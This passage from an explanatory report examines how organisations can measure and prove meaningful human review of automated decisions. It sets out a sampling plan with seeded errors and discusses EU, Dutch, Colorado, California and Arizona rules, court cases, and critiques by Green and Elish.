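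Re-performance helps only if someone acts on the results. The rating agency in Griffin and Tang's study does not appear to have acted on its surveillance department's less favourable results. A sampling scheme therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for what to do when the error rate is too high. The employer might send a wider range of cases to people, or suspend the model for a certain kind of case.

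### A plan for 10,000 assessments a month

The numbers in this plan are illustrative. Suppose a model produces 10,000 yes-or-no assessments a month, of which 500 are wrong. Its confidence is high for 8,000 of them, of which 2% are wrong, and lower for the other 2,000, of which 17% are wrong. As in the earlier examples, reviewers correct half of the wrong assessments they see and wrongly change 2% of the right ones, so their break-even error rate is 3.8%.

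The employer accepts the model's assessments in the confident cases and sends the rest to reviewers, because 2% is below 3.8% and 17% is far above it.

| Cases | Number | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the model | 8,000 | 160 | 160 |
| Routed to reviewers | 2,000 | 340 | 203 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 363 |

If the reviewers checked all 10,000 assessments with the same skill, 440 errors would remain. They would correct 80 more errors among the confident cases but create 157 new ones.

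The employer then adds four kinds of check each month:

- It plants 100 seeded errors among the routed cases, 25 of each of four kinds.
- It has someone re-perform all 203 cases in which a reviewer overrode the model.
- It has someone re-perform 200 of the 1,797 routed cases that reviewers approved, chosen at random.
- It has someone re-perform 400 of the 8,000 cases that the model settled alone, also chosen at random.

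The plan covers every override because all false overrides are among them. About 33 of the 203 overrides would be false. A random sample of 400 routed cases would take about as much work but include only about seven false overrides, too few to estimate *f* well.

The sample of approved cases should contain about 19 missed errors. This implies about 170 among all the approved cases, give or take 70. Since the reviewers corrected another 170, *d* for real errors is about 50%. The table gives 95% ranges for the employer's estimate of each rate, assuming errors are independent.

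| Rate | True value | Range after one month | Range after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* for seeded errors | 50% | 40–60% | 47–53% |
| *d* for real errors | 50% | 39–61% | 47–53% |
| *f* | 2% | 1.4–2.8% | 1.8–2.2% |
| Error rate of cases the model settled | 2% | 0.9–3.9% | 1.6–2.4% |

One month of data is enough to detect a large drop in *d*. If a heavier workload cut *d* from 50% to 25%, reviewers would catch about 25 of the 100 seeded errors instead of 50, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. A decline from 50% to 45% could take a year or more to confirm. The monthly figures for each kind of seeded error are even less precise, because 25 cases give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

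The employer can also check the two estimates of *d* against each other. If reviewers caught 80% of seeded errors but only 50% of real ones, the seeded errors would be too easy, and the employer should replace them with harder ones.

The monthly range for the cases the model settled alone extends just above the break-even rate of 3.8%, so it is too early for the employer to conclude that these cases need no review. After three months and 1,200 cases, the range would narrow to about 1.3–3.0%. The break-even rate may also differ for these cases, because *d* and *f* come from the harder cases routed to reviewers. The employer could test this by sending reviewers a few hundred cases the model was confident about, then re-performing those cases too.

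People who redo assessments also make mistakes. Someone who is wrong in 5% of cases will wrongly dispute about 20 of the 400 assessments that the model settled, when only eight of the 400 are actually wrong. The employer should therefore send every disagreement to a second person, as in the confirmation tree, which would add about 90 judgements a month.

If a review takes 5 minutes, a re-performance takes 20 and preparing a seeded error takes 10, the whole plan takes about 490 hours a month, compared with about 830 for approving all 10,000 assessments individually. If the re-performances finish before the assessments take effect and the second opinions are right, the re-performances remove another 60 errors, leaving about 300.

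The re-performers need better evidence than the reviewers had. If they see only the same screen, they cannot find errors in data that the screen leaves out, and the plan will count those assessments as right. For a credit application like the woman's, the re-performer should be able to call the other bank and ask for her limit.

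## What do laws and courts accept as a real human review?

An employer that adopted this plan would go well beyond its legal duties, because none of the laws and rulings described below requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. They do require more than a signature. Early rules depended on whether a person took part in the decision, while later ones also depend on what that person knew, examined and could change.

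### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

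Because the rule covered decisions based "solely" on automation, it seemed that an organization could easily avoid it by having an employee sign everything. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes a 2019 warning by the researcher Ben Wagner that rules for purely automated decisions don't apply when people rubber-stamp them. EU privacy regulators had already tried to close this gap with 2018 guidelines that call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

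In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone credit after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA explained in broad terms how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to do so.

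A vendor's score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank officer signs off on the decision. The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply, but the German court that referred the case had noted that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

Companies also have less scope than before to withhold an explanation by claiming trade secrecy. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

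### Uber's reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's review of several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said that specialised staff in Kraków had investigated, but it had to show that their review was real. The court found that the staff's involvement seemed little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown how well qualified they were and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

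Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 for fully automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. The authority found that software had temporarily blocked accounts for suspected fraud and permanently closed some for low ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers these decisions were automated. Uber is appealing and says that people now take part in such decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

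Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm, points out that the duty to review falls on whichever organisation makes the decision about the person. A bank can make its vendor responsible for testing and documentation, but it cannot contract out the review. He recommends checking that reviewers can see why the system flagged someone, have the time and authority to disagree, and disagree often enough to show that they can. How often they disagree is a poor test if the model is rarely wrong.

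### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on them too much ("automation bias"). Under Article 26, the organisation using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

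Awareness alone may not prevent over-reliance, since a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce it in Puppart and Aru's experiment. Article 15 may help more, because it requires developers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. A reviewer would then have some idea of the model's error rate, but she could not tell from an average which assessments to doubt.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. At the strictest setting in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, volunteers accepted 21% of the false matches. If two such reviewers made independent mistakes, both would accept about 4% of them. But a good lookalike may well deceive both reviewers, and requiring two approvals also means rejecting more genuine matches.

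These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Colorado's presumption

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares two sets of American rules that take effect on 1 January 2027 and treat human review very differently. California's privacy regulations cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement, so adequate human review takes the system outside the regulations. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

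Colorado's SB 26-189 covers a tool if its output affects the result of a decision about, for example, a job, a loan or housing, and is more than a trivial factor in that decision. BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that the law has no general exception for human review. An employer that uses a covered tool must tell applicants about it, explain rejections and offer a human review afterwards.

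Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provisions. If a tool produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided:

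- independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and expertise to make their own judgement.

A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. Because she saw the scores, the law is presumed to cover the tool, but the employer can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of her review. If she just hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer cannot rebut it. The presumption does not mean that the employer discriminated or chose the wrong candidate.

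The rule became stricter during drafting. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that the October draft applied the presumption only when the decision matched the tool's output. In the adopted text quoted by Staney, seeing the output is enough to trigger the presumption. Treating disagreement as evidence of independence is reasonable in a single case, but it could encourage employers to accumulate overrides, including bad ones, as proof of independent review.

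Under one of two standards proposed in August, an employer could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the AI's output (National Law Review, *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing*, 2026). This would have been better evidence of a real review than showing that the reviewer had time and authority, because it would have ruled out anchoring on the output.

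The loan officer's review could pass Colorado's test. The bank could document that he read the file, had enough time, knew his job and could have approved the loan, even though he could not know how the model treated the missing credit limit.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) also called on developers to explain how to monitor a tool and, where appropriate, how to find the main factors behind its output. A developer that withheld a trade secret would still have had to provide enough information in another form to meet its legal duties. If developers had to disclose known limitations in useful detail, the bank might learn about the substitution rule and warn its officers.

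Colorado's law excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. A generative AI model that summarises a job application without scoring it may therefore fall outside the law, even though a summary that leaves out the applicant's best work could easily affect the decision.

Enforcement is uncertain. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules become final only after a formal legal opinion, filing and publication. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion. Staney adds that only the attorney general can bring cases and that companies have 60 days to correct violations.

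### Corroborating a dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' summary of law firms' analyses, from 1 July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or judges it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

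SB 947 requires more than a power to override. The reviewer must find supporting evidence, and a score that nobody can support fails by default. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system automatically generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon later said that supervisors could override the process, but that power alone would not show that any supervisor had looked at a case.

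Looking for evidence to support a warning is still a weaker check than judging the case independently. A manager asked to corroborate the warning may, like some auditors, give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Her own evaluation of the worker may also rest on figures from the same system, in which case it isn't independent evidence. The duty applies only when an employer relies "primarily" on a system, which gives employers a reason to describe the score as one factor among many.

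Under SB 947, the worker receives a notice after the decision stating that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated its output. The worker can also request a description of the data used. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required notice in advance, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Workers cannot sue under SB 947. Public officials enforce it, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

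### Denials approved in bulk

Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, a medical director must individually review a case before a health insurer can deny a claim or a request for advance approval as not medically necessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which covers AI models as well as colleagues.

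Reports of insurers' doctors denying claims in bulk helped prompt laws of this kind. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described a system called PxDx, which checked whether each test or procedure matched a diagnosis that Cigna accepted for it. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that he could deny 50 claims in ten seconds.

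Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx used simple matching rather than AI, sped up payments for routine procedures, and was applied only after patients had received care. Patients have sued, but no court has found after a trial that the reviews were unlawful. The 1.2-second figure is a journalist's, taken from company records. If it is right, the doctors cannot have read the patients' records in that time, but the figure cannot be used to tell how many of the denials were wrong.

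A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the model to override doctors' judgement even though 90% of its denials were wrong. They base the 90% figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate could be far higher than the model's error rate. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims continue. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

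Arizona's rule would clearly forbid a doctor from signing 50 unread denials at once. Its effect is less clear for a doctor who spends two minutes on each file with the recommended denial on the screen. She has reviewed each case individually, but her judgement may not be independent.

### Green's objection

Laws that require human review may do harm if people trust the review more than they should. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined about 40 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that all three approaches depend on people judging when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests they cannot do reliably. He concluded that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt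 a faulty tool because a person will check it, then blame that person when the check fails.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. If the evidence showed that the people overseeing the algorithm missed most of its errors, the agency could not count their approval as a safeguard.

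The newer rules only partly address this. Under Colorado's list of evidence, which is much more specific than the word "meaningful", the employer must prove that the reviewer had time and expertise. But it can do this without testing whether its reviewers catch errors. The AI Act comes closer by requiring developers to state a system's accuracy, but not the accuracy of the people who check it. A legislature could require organisations to measure and report how often reviewers catch the system's errors and how often they override correct assessments.

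Green's proposal also has drawbacks. Testing reviewers takes time and cases with known answers, which a small agency may lack. Delaying a new system does harm if the existing process is worse. His argument concerns governments, which answer to voters. A private bank would have no obvious equivalent of public approval, although a regulator could demand the same evidence from it.

### Who takes the blame

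The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when something goes wrong, people tend to blame the nearest operator, however little control that person had over the machine. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had left them with little practice for such an emergency.

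Elish wrote about people operating machines, so her argument applies to sign-off by analogy. The analogy is close in the loan officer's case because his name is on the refusal, even though the vendor chose the substitution rule and the bank chose the vendor.

The laws described here mostly do not punish the reviewer. The Dutch authority fined Uber, and SB 947's penalties apply to employers. Professionals are more exposed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined the lawyers personally. An employer can also discipline a reviewer even if the law does not punish her. Colorado's rule might help her by giving the employer a reason to provide enough time and authority. But if the employer keeps records stating that she had both, it could use them to argue that a mistake was hers.

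### Someone to appeal to

Human review can make decisions more accountable to the people they affect, even if the reviewer catches few errors beforehand. Someone refused by a machine needs a person who will listen, can change the result and has to give reasons.

An appeal can also add facts that the first review lacked. If the bank tells the woman who applied for the credit card that it refused her partly for using too much of her credit, she can send a statement showing her other card's limit. The officer can then correct the decision without seeing the model.

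Colorado's rules provide for this kind of review. According to Staney, a company must confirm a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the act requires the reviewer to have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The company has to offer a review only where doing so is commercially reasonable. The adopted rules specify when the company may decline, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

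An appeal works only if the person knows what to challenge. If the bank had told the woman only that she did not meet its standards, she would have had no reason to mention her credit limit. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed Contestability's *Making review rights usable* as a comment with Colorado's rule-makers in October 2026. The comment argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong, and it calls for records of what reviewers actually considered.

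Appeals also correct only mistaken refusals, because an applicant who received a loan by mistake has no reason to complain. Many people with good cases never appeal because they lack time, money or confidence. A bank that relied on appeals to find its model's errors would miss both groups.
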